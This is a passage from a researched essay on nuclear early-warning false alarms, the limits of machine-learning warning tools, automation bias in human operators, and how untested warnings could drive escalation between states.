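| Type of conference | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
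|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, with senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

Possible threats came up about once every four days, and officers dismissed nearly all of them at the first stage. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, places the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference.

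One of the four conferences concerned a real launch. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise included four missile launches, and the possible landing area of one missile included part of the United States. The conference ended five minutes later, when the impact points turned out to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The prediction from the sensor data could therefore be checked against where the missiles landed.

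Test launches come one or a few at a time, so nobody has observed how the whole system would cope with hundreds of missiles at once, or with nuclear explosions near its radars. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether officers busy tracing stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed it.

### The second sensor

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning engine, and radars check the satellites' warnings by bouncing radio waves off the missile itself. Engineers call this use of two different physical measurements "dual phenomenology". In a Soviet attack, the satellites would have detected the launches first. Coastal radars would have detected submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars would have detected intercontinental missiles several minutes after that.

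The check works because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame, but it returns no radar echo. In 1960 echoes from the moon caused a radar in Greenland to report a missile attack, but they would not trigger an infrared satellite. If a satellite and a radar each report a false launch on one day in 100, and the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only about once in 27 years. If each detects 99 per cent of real launches, requiring both to report a launch reduces detection only slightly, to about 98 per cent.

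This protection depends on keeping the two reports separate until they reach the people who compare them. In 1979 and 1980, false data entered the American system through the computers that relayed the sensors' results.

### Two American computer failures

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, engineers were testing software with a simulated attack, which got into the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it. Most accounts say instead that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake.

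In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a military aide at the White House, passed on Brown's account of how officers caught the error. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly and noticed the contradictions within a minute. They judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the moment the test data appeared. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

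At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, more. SAC's bomber crews started their engines while its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers had no display of the messages their computers were sending.

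According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the attack data differed between command posts. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The same component had caused a six-second alarm on 28 May, which nobody acted on. After 3 June, engineers changed the program to recognise the error. When NORAD tried to reproduce the fault on 6 June, the new check did not immediately identify it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

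NORAD then addressed two known causes by changing the format of its test messages and building a separate test centre for $16 million. False reports continued, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of 1985 testimony.

Popular histories often confuse the two alarms. In the best-known story, a 3 a.m. call about a Soviet attack woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. A second call put the attack at 2,200 missiles, and he was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date this to November 1979. Kimball (2019), in a nearly identical text to the latter, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, and 2,200 is the kind of number a chip turning zeros into twos would produce. But Robert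 Gates, whose memoir the archive quotes for the story, attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an earlier call, which Odom took on 3 October 1979, about a supposed missile launch off Oregon.

Inter Press Service also reports that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, but Brown wrote at the time that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Bomber crews did start their engines, but in June 1980.

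### Sunlight and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that had to validate such reports. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. They think high clouds over the field reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. Soviet designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep reflected sunlight out, but near the autumn equinox that angle let it in.

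Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Soviet radars could have shown whether he was right, but they would have detected missiles about 15 minutes later than the satellites. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that the sun could not dazzle both at once.

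The rocket that alarmed Russia on 25 January 1995 was a real one that NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. Russian radars could measure little more than its speed and height, which matched those of an American Trident missile. Its burnt-out third stage trailed behind it as a Trident's first stage would, and it dropped its nose cone at a similar height. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but across the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

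President Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. Russian satellites could show that no missiles had left the American missile fields, but they did not cover the parts of the oceans from which Tridents might be launched. Forden and colleagues think this gap may explain why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

Test launches would not have revealed any of these four faults. The American sensors were working when the computers behind them failed, an unforeseen alignment of sun and cloud caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm, and the Russian radars tracked a real rocket but misidentified its type. Measured sensitivity applies to conditions like those in the tests. A pre-launch warning system would also encounter unforeseen conditions, but without first having passed ordinary tests.

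### No radar for intent

A false launch alarm cannot last long, because a missile that has left its silo must soon appear on radar and its warheads must arrive within about half an hour. A forecast that another state is preparing to attack has no such deadline. If no attack comes this month, the forecaster can say that the state has postponed it.

Petrov's alarm and the NATO exercise Able Archer were six weeks apart. The absence of explosions would soon have shown that Petrov's alarm was false, but historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack during the exercise. The secret 1990 American review became public only in October 2015, after a 12-year effort to obtain it, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

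A second source can confirm that forces have moved, but not why. A photograph, an intercepted message and an agent's report may together prove that mobile launchers have left their base without showing whether they left to attack or to avoid being hit. Only something like an intercepted attack order could confirm intent, and no government can count on getting one.

The United States nevertheless made plans that depended on such a judgment. Its first integrated nuclear war plan, approved in 1960, included an option for preemptive strikes, which assumed that intelligence would show that an enemy attack was imminent. The National Security Archive remarks that whether anyone would detect the signs or interpret them properly is "another matter".

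Petrov also relied on a judgment about intent. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes his later explanation: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." In terms of Bayes' rule, he thought five reported launches were far more probable if the satellite was faulty than if war had begun. He had good reason to suspect the satellite system, which had entered service only that year. But nobody had ever started a war between nuclear powers, so he could not know how many missiles an attacker would launch first.

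A state might well begin with a few missiles, to kill the enemy's leaders or blind its radars. In 1995, a single Norwegian rocket caused alarm because it seemed to pose that danger. Petrov's expectation that a real attack would be large could also have led an officer to believe a false alarm. The false attack of November 1979 looked exactly like the all-out strike that American officers had prepared for (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The sensor data showed that it was false, regardless of what anyone thought a real attack should look like.

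Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false, but this does not show that his expectation of how a nuclear war would start was correct. Radar could check the reported launch within minutes. A pre-launch warning tool relies on many such expectations, one for each indicator, and there may be no later measurement to correct them.

### What machine learning could improve

Sankaran proposes training an algorithm on past false alerts so that it can quickly check whether a new launch alarm is genuine, which could give frightened leaders reasons for restraint. The idea is promising for catching sensor errors because there are thousands of records of harmless heat sources and real launches. Russian satellites also send nearly all their raw data to the ground, so Russia has a detailed history of sunlight, cloud and other natural backgrounds. A program could learn from such data what reflected sunlight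 looks like in each season, and engineers could test it on launches left out of its training data.

It would help less with failures elsewhere in the system. In November 1979, a program that read NORAD's processed display would have found a convincing attack, because the display was showing a simulation that engineers had designed to look like one. A program that read the raw sensor data would have found no attack, but officers who compared the display with that data saw this within a minute. SIPRI lists a lack of good-quality data among the obstacles to using advanced AI in nuclear systems, and serious false alarms are especially scarce. A program trained only on them could learn to call every alarm false. Test launches would teach it to recognise a missile in flight, but not to tell whether that missile was the start of a war.

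Suppose a new program removed nine-tenths of false launch alarms and caught all of the next 300 real launches. By the rule of three, its miss rate for similar launches would be below about 1 per cent. These results would not show that the program could tell why a launcher had left its base. Rocket exhaust glows in the same infrared bands whatever the purpose of the launch, and nobody can fire such a missile without producing it. Preparations for an attack, however, depend on a state's plans, which it can change or hide. If a company sold one product for both tasks, it could truthfully advertise the launch results, and a buyer might easily assume that they also covered the attack forecasts.

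## How people respond to a machine's warning

The usual safeguard against an unreliable tool is a person who reviews its output before anyone acts on it. Reviewers have caught errors, as American officers did in November 1979 by checking the raw sensor data. But a reviewer needs something to compare the output with, or at least some experience of how often the tool is right, and an officer who receives a pre-launch warning may have neither.

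### What an officer learns from quiet days

People normally learn how far to trust an instrument by seeing it succeed and fail. An officer who used the illustrative tool described earlier for three years would see one alarm on average, almost certainly a false one, and would have a one-in-three chance of seeing none. He would have the same experience with a tool that gave false alarms just as often but could not detect an attack.

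An operator who has never seen how the warning tool performs in a real attack will still form habits from using it. After more than a thousand days with no alarm and no attack, he learns to trust that no alarm means no attack. If the only alarm he saw was false, he also learns to doubt the tool's alarms.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors with automated aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Researchers divide these errors into errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation.

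### Missing what the machine misses

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that displayed a prompt when something needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and the map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate.

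The flights contained 100 events, and for six of them the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and 23 per cent followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An officer who says he doesn't fully trust a warning tool may therefore still fail to check it.

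Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right often enough to outweigh the errors it caused, but a warning tool might not be. Suppose that analysts working alone would recognise 40 per cent of attack preparations, but with a tool would recognise only 20 per cent of those it misses. If they act on every correct alert, a tool that detects 50 per cent of preparations raises the total recognised to 60 per cent, while one that detects 10 per cent lowers it to 28 per cent. A tool must detect 25 per cent to break even, and no government can measure whether its tool does.

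Adding a second person may not help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of events they missed. The experiment had only about eight individuals or pairs for each combination of conditions, so it could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The second student also had to do multiplication problems, which would be distracting.

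Alberdi (2009) argues that "over-reliance" is a misleading name for such errors because they have several causes, while the name suggests that training or stricter procedures will cure them. Telling people to check alerts is especially unlikely to prevent errors of omission, since in those cases there is no alert to check.

Professionals are also prone to relying too much on automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits on airline-style simulator flights. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. When pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. An officer explaining why he believed a warning might likewise recall supporting signs that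 he never saw, which would make it harder to learn from the incident.

### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide within 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing.

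In an experiment, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. But the pattern suggests a little knowledge of AI can make people more willing to defer to it, so a short introductory course for warning officers could have the opposite of the intended effect.

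In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the 2022 survey. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds, including those where the advice was correct, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and civilians about 18 per cent.

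Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. However, cadets who volunteer for a survey may differ from other people in unmeasured ways, and they are not experienced warning officers. The experiment covered only errors of commission.

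Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but that figure may be too high. The paper describes it as covering only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, and counts 1,592 of them. But the 702 participants had five easy rounds each, and the algorithm gave advice in four-ninths of those, which would make only 1,560 rounds with advice, whether it agreed with the participant or not. If the paper's total includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice were already right.

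The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it gave the cadets no advantage here, because the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. The same habit could lead an officer to defer to a nuclear warning tool because it had passed extensive tests on missile launches.

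The advice in these experiments was only a label, friend or enemy. A language model would add a page of fluent reasons, which would give an analyst more facts to check but also more reasons to agree. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, and cite a 2025 review which found that poorly designed explanations can increase misplaced trust. The cadets might therefore be less able to resist a wrong written assessment than a wrong label.

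### From the laboratory to the warning centre

These experiments differ from nuclear warning mainly in that participants could usually find the right answer by looking. Skitka's students had gauges that were always accurate, and in the easier aircraft rounds the identifying features were visible. An officer has no gauge for another government's intentions, so even a careful check may leave him no more certain than before.

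The students dealt with 100 events in little more than an hour, whereas an officer may wait years for one alarm. The students had ten seconds to judge each event alone, but an officer should have hours or days to investigate and colleagues to consult, which could prevent hasty errors. The students also risked nothing, while an officer would be thinking about a possible nuclear war. It is hard to say whether fear would make him check more carefully or believe the alarm more readily.

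Political leaders may react differently from the general public. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and members of Parliament about nuclear threats from a country with an automated launch system. The citizens thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not. The experiment was about threats rather than warnings, but it is still a reason to be cautious about using public surveys to predict how leaders would treat a machine's output.

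These errors happen in combat as well as in laboratories. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had the authority to hold fire. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the accidents began with an error in an automated decision aid, and the parts that failed included the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An established practice of relying on the automated settings made matters worse.

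The individual operator was thus only part of the problem, because his organisation had already taught him how much to trust the machine. Engineers could at least test Patriot against real aircraft and missiles. A warning centre would also have to tell its officers how much to trust a pre-launch tool, but without any such tests. Procedures can distort what people report, as they did when Soviet officers reported signs for RYaN that they did not believe.

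Having people overrule the machine whenever they disagree with it would not be safe either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### What the screen shows

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite sensor detected a bright flash, which the computer interpreted as a missile launch. Stanislav Petrov's display showed a launch, and he had to question that conclusion himself. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that poorly applied automation could make early-warning systems harder for their users to understand, and that users might then defer to the system in a crisis instead of using their own judgment.

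A pre-launch tool could show its users what the sensors recorded, a probability of attack, or a verdict. The table gives an invented example of each for a night when eleven missile launchers leave a base.

| What the display shows | Example | Time it takes | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | "Eleven launchers have left since 02:00. Usual number: 0 to 3. Last clear image: 06:10." | Possibly hours, to compare with other reports | What the movement means |
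| Probability | "Chance of attack preparations: 0.9 per cent." | Seconds to read, much longer to question | How the tool got the figure, and whether it is high enough to act on |
| Verdict | "Attack preparations detected." | Seconds | What the sensors recorded |

A verdict makes most sense for launch detection, where minutes matter and a second sensor will soon confirm or contradict it. Before a launch there is usually more time, so saving an hour of interpretation matters less, and a verdict makes an innocent explanation harder to find. For example, an analyst who reads only "attack preparations detected" has to find out that eleven launchers have left before asking whether an exercise is due.

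Showing only observations also has drawbacks. A program that flags five unusual events a day gives analysts five small investigations, and in a crisis it could flag dozens. A president is unlikely to want a list of launcher movements, so somebody will have to turn it into a judgment first. That person's wording may hide the uncertainty just as a machine's conclusion would.

A probability looks like a good compromise, but readers can easily misunderstand it. For the illustrative tool on an ordinary day, all these statements about the same alarm are true:

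- The alarm is 950 times as likely on a day with attack preparations as on a day without.
- The chance of attack preparations has risen from 0.001 per cent to 0.9 per cent.
- There is a 99.1 per cent chance that no attack is in preparation.

A leader who read only the first might put his forces on alert, while one who read only the last might do nothing. The figure of 0.9 per cent also depends on guesses. If the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10 to 95 per cent, and the base rate anywhere from 1 day in a million to 1 in 10,000, the chance of attack preparations is between 0.01 and 9 per cent. Displaying this range would be less misleading, but it would leave the reader with a harder decision.

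A statement under the verdict such as "nobody has tested this tool on a real attack" may work better than an instruction to be careful. Skitka's "Verify" label had no measurable effect, but the cadets did respond to information about how well tested their adviser was. The exact wording would need its own experiment, because officers may stop reading any sentence they see every day for years.

### When people stop listening

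People can also distrust a machine too much after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three, participants used application files to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model also made forecasts for the same students and states. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

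The human forecasters' errors were always larger than the model's, by 15 to 29 per cent for the students and 90 to 97 per cent for the states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a person's errors did not consistently reduce confidence in the person. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better, but this group too was less likely to bet on it.

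Those participants saw the model succeed as well as fail. An officer with a pre-launch tool would see only its failures, so he might lose confidence even faster. His loss of confidence would be harder to call a mistake, though, because the experimenters knew that their model was better than the people, and nobody knows whether a warning tool is.

Officers are right to lose some confidence in a tool after repeated false alarms. If a tool that should give one false alarm in three years gives ten in a single year, its false-alarm rate is about 2.7 per cent a day. Its likelihood ratio falls from 950 to about 35, and the chance that an alarm on an ordinary day is genuine falls from 0.9 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

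Someone who has learned to dismiss a tool's alarms may keep doing so when circumstances change. If attack preparations were under way on 1 day in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm from the same tool would mean about a 3 per cent chance of such preparations, provided that the crisis did not cause more false alarms. That is roughly a hundred times the chance in ordinary times, and too high to dismiss out of habit. Israel's surprise in October 1973, after a false alarm in May, shows how dangerous this habit can be.

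Inattention also reduces the sensitivity of the whole warning system, and tests of the software alone would not reveal this. If a tool flags 95 per cent of attack preparations but its users investigate only half of its alarms, the tool and its users together will catch about 48 per cent.

One remedy is to raise the tool's alarm threshold, but it would then miss more attacks. Another is to give users some control. Dietvorst (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can slightly modify its forecasts. An officer who could lower a score because he knew about a planned exercise might keep paying attention to the tool, but with no attacks to test against, nobody could check whether his corrections made it more accurate.

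Managers could also occasionally insert simulated attacks into the data, so that officers would see the tool give a correct alarm. This would keep officers alert and show whether they still investigated alarms. But they would learn to look for the signs the designers had put into the simulations, and they might mistake a real alarm for a drill, or a drill for a real attack.

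## What may be done on a warning that cannot be checked

A government that receives a warning has to decide what to do, even if it decides to ignore it. An untested warning may be reason enough to photograph a missile base again, because a needless photograph does almost no harm, but would be a very poor reason to launch a missile.

### How likely an attack must be before a government acts

Suppose a government is considering one particular response. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is in preparation, *C* the cost of the response if no attack is coming, and *B* its benefit if one is. The government should act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

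*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The rule for sending an analyst an alert has the same form, but each response has its own harms and benefits, so each has its own threshold. The figures below are illustrative, on a scale where the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake is 1.

| Response | *C* | *B* | Act if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a discreet second look | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.02% |
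| Disperse the bombers | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Strike first | 1 | 0.2 | 83% |

The benefit of 0.2 for striking first assumes that destroying some of the enemy's missiles would prevent a fifth of the damage from a war that was coming anyway. A second look has a benefit because early confirmation would give leaders time to negotiate and protect their forces.

When the illustrative tool raises an alarm on an ordinary day, the chance that an attack is being prepared is about 0.9 per cent. At that probability, the expected benefit of a second look is about 45 times the expected loss. For dispersing the bombers, the two are about equal, and for striking first, the expected loss is about 550 times the expected benefit.

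The 0.9 per cent figure is a guess. Other plausible values for the tool's sensitivity and the base rate gave anything from 0.01 to 9 per cent. Striking first is unjustified over that whole range, and a second look is justified over nearly all of it. The uncertainty matters most for the responses in between, such as dispersing the bombers, which makes sense at 9 per cent but not at 0.01 per cent.

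A government that cannot narrow the range should average the figures, weighting each by how plausible it finds it. If it thinks 0.01 per cent is nine times as plausible as 9 per cent, the average is about 0.9 per cent, and almost all of that comes from the less plausible figure. A small change in how plausible it finds the higher figure could therefore determine whether it moves the bombers.

*C* and *B* are guesses too, but no reasonable values would justify striking first on a warning with a 0.9 per cent chance of being correct, since *B* would have to be about 110 times *C*. If a needless nuclear war is at least as bad as the damage that a first strike could prevent, the threshold is at least 50 per cent.

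A leader who counted only his own country's losses might reject that condition. Suppose he believes his country would lose a tenth as much in a war in which he strikes first as it would by absorbing an attack. If the loss from absorbing an attack is set at 1, *C* is 0.1 and *B* is 0.9, so his threshold is 10 per cent. A single mistake could push the illustrative tool's estimate above that threshold. If its designers assumed that false alarms were as rare in a crisis as in ordinary times, it would report a 49 per cent chance of attack when the correct figure was 0.9 per cent.

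### Why states set different thresholds

Secure retaliatory forces on both sides make striking first less attractive. A state whose enemy has submarines hidden at sea cannot prevent retaliation, so *B* is small and the threshold is high. A state that has such submarines itself can still retaliate if it misses the signs of an attack, so it gains less from reacting early.

Suppose that putting land-based missiles on alert does 0.005 units of harm if no attack is coming. If one is coming, the alert does 0.01 units of good for a state with submarines at sea and 0.3 units for a state whose missiles are all exposed. The first state should go on alert only if the chance of attack is above 33 per cent, and the second only if it is above 1.6 per cent. If both received a warning of a 5 per cent chance of attack, only the exposed state should put its missiles on alert.

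Horowitz and colleagues expected this difference to affect how states use automation. They argued that states worried about their ability to retaliate would be the most willing to accept automation's risks.

China is the most studied example. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) describes a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on military uses of AI and autonomy. They came from universities, defence companies and military institutes, and most proposed modest improvements to existing equipment. According to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with not missing an attack. But their writings were technical, and their priorities may differ from those of the leaders who would decide whether to launch.

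Newer evidence supports this view but doesn't prove it. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China has radars and infrared satellites meant to let it fire back before an incoming strike lands. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* found that this move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data. Richter and Tom also cite praise in 2025 for a research director in the Rocket Force, China's land-based missile force, who had removed security measures that slowed command procedures.

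Chinese specialists are aware of false alarms. In 2021, one of them used the American and Soviet alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation in the armed forces' newspaper. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised their readiness. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably prefers technical remedies to procedures that would slow a response. They rely partly on having found few published proposals for such procedures, which is weak evidence about a secret system, and they acknowledge that high confidence is impossible. Their evidence concerns missiles in flight. China might be more cautious about signs that an attack is being prepared, since it would have more time to check them.

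A single country can also set different thresholds for different purposes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored US Strategic Command order on missile warning and finds that, for regional attacks, American doctrine accepts possible false warnings to gain more time to alert people. That is sensible if the alert sends troops to shelters, because a needless hour in a shelter does little harm, but it would be reckless if the alert raised the readiness of nuclear missiles.

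### How two tools can alarm each other

So far we have treated the downside of a precaution as a fixed number. In a crisis, it depends on the adversary, who may also have a warning tool and may mistake the precaution for a sign of attack.

Suppose countries X and Y each have such a tool and neither plans to attack. Each tool starts from a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other country is preparing to attack, and its designers have given every new sign of preparation a likelihood ratio of 10.

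| Step | Event | Tool that detects it | Its new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X begins a large exercise | Y's | 1% |
| 2 | Y disperses its bombers | X's | 1% |
| 3 | X sends more submarines to sea | Y's | 9% |
| 4 | Y moves its mobile missiles out of garrison | X's | 9% |
| 5 | X puts its missile crews on full alert | Y's | 50% |
| 6 | Y does the same | X's | 50% |
| 7 | X moves its leaders into bunkers | Y's | 91% |

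After seven steps, all of them precautions, the estimate from Y's tool has passed the 83 per cent threshold for striking first. The tools have made a form of the double-counting error. X's tool treats the dispersal of Y's bombers as evidence of a hidden plan, although X's own exercise caused it. A frightened state would disperse its bombers whether or not it meant to attack, so the true likelihood ratio is close to one and the estimate should hardly have moved.

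Developers could reduce this error by giving each tool a record of its own side's movements. They would also have to estimate how the adversary responds to each movement, and there are very few crises to learn from. Some of a country's own operations may be secret even from the analysts who watch the adversary.

Even a perfect correction would not remove the danger. By step 5, Y's leaders may believe an attack is as likely as not and begin to consider striking first. X's leaders would then have a real threat to fear, and a tool that correctly reported this change would frighten them further.

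*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, explains why sensible leaders might take such steps. They need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could have read them as a political signal, coercion or preparation for war, and could have raised their own readiness before they knew which. Phua fears that faster warning will leave less time to test such interpretations, though he does not claim that AI caused any past crisis.

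The loop can also stop at any step. Officers may decide not to respond, as American officers did when Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer 83. An analyst may notice that the other side moved only after their own side did. But a government that has automated its alerts, or taught its staff to follow them, has fewer chances to stop the loop.

The calculation should include the risk of provoking the adversary. If dispersing the bombers adds a 1 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake, the expected harm of dispersal rises from 0.001 to 0.011 and its threshold rises from 1 to about 10 per cent. The 0.9 per cent warning, which was almost enough to justify dispersal, is then far below the threshold. A second look that the adversary cannot detect does not add this risk, so its threshold stays low.

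This loop could run for weeks because no missile is in flight to set a deadline, which gives leaders more time both to think and to move forces. Acton argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that confusing nuclear with non-nuclear weapons may be more dangerous before launch than after it, partly because governments have time before launch for responses that would be impossible with missiles in the air. He adds that a false negative can increase the risk of escalation only before launch. For example, an air force that mistook nuclear-armed launchers for conventional ones might bomb them.

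A similar loop can develop in peacetime. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could lead a state to automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt a launch-on-warning posture. Its rival would then have less time to correct a mistake in any future crisis.

### Whether the tools would calm a crisis

RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first. Supporters of warning tools think the tools could strengthen stability by showing leaders that no attack is coming. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders more time to consider a response.

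*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) describes a 2018 report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that nuclear powers often cannot guess each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance could give their leaders more credible information. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI might also make early warning more reliable and help inspectors check that states were keeping to arms control agreements.

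Reassurance works best when it is based on a physical fact. Suppose a leader hears a rumour that the other side is arming its bombers, and software that has checked the warhead depots every hour reports that no convoy has left. This is good evidence against that form of attack, even though nobody has tested the software on a real one. It is not evidence against an attack with missiles that already carry their warheads. A general report that "no attack preparations" are under way is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how likely the tool is to detect such preparations.

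Earlier diplomacy is another plausible benefit. A government that notices unusual activity a week sooner can ask about it before either side has moved its forces. If nothing was wrong, the only loss is the time spent on a telephone call. The threshold for calling should be close to the threshold for a second look, provided the caller asks a question rather than making an accusation.

The best objection to this case is that surveillance good enough to reassure can also find targets. A satellite that shows mobile missiles in their garrison also shows where to bomb them. Chen and Zhu reported Chinese and Russian fears that American technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten the two countries' ability to retaliate. Chen and Zhu thought this could increase the pressure on leaders to strike first, and suggested that the state being watched might attack the sensors, deceive the software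 or hide its forces. Any of these responses would make the watching state's tool less reliable and its leaders more nervous.

Faster warning may not give leaders more time. If both sides detect movements an hour sooner, both may also respond an hour sooner. And a leader who trusts a false estimate will use any extra time to prepare for the wrong danger.

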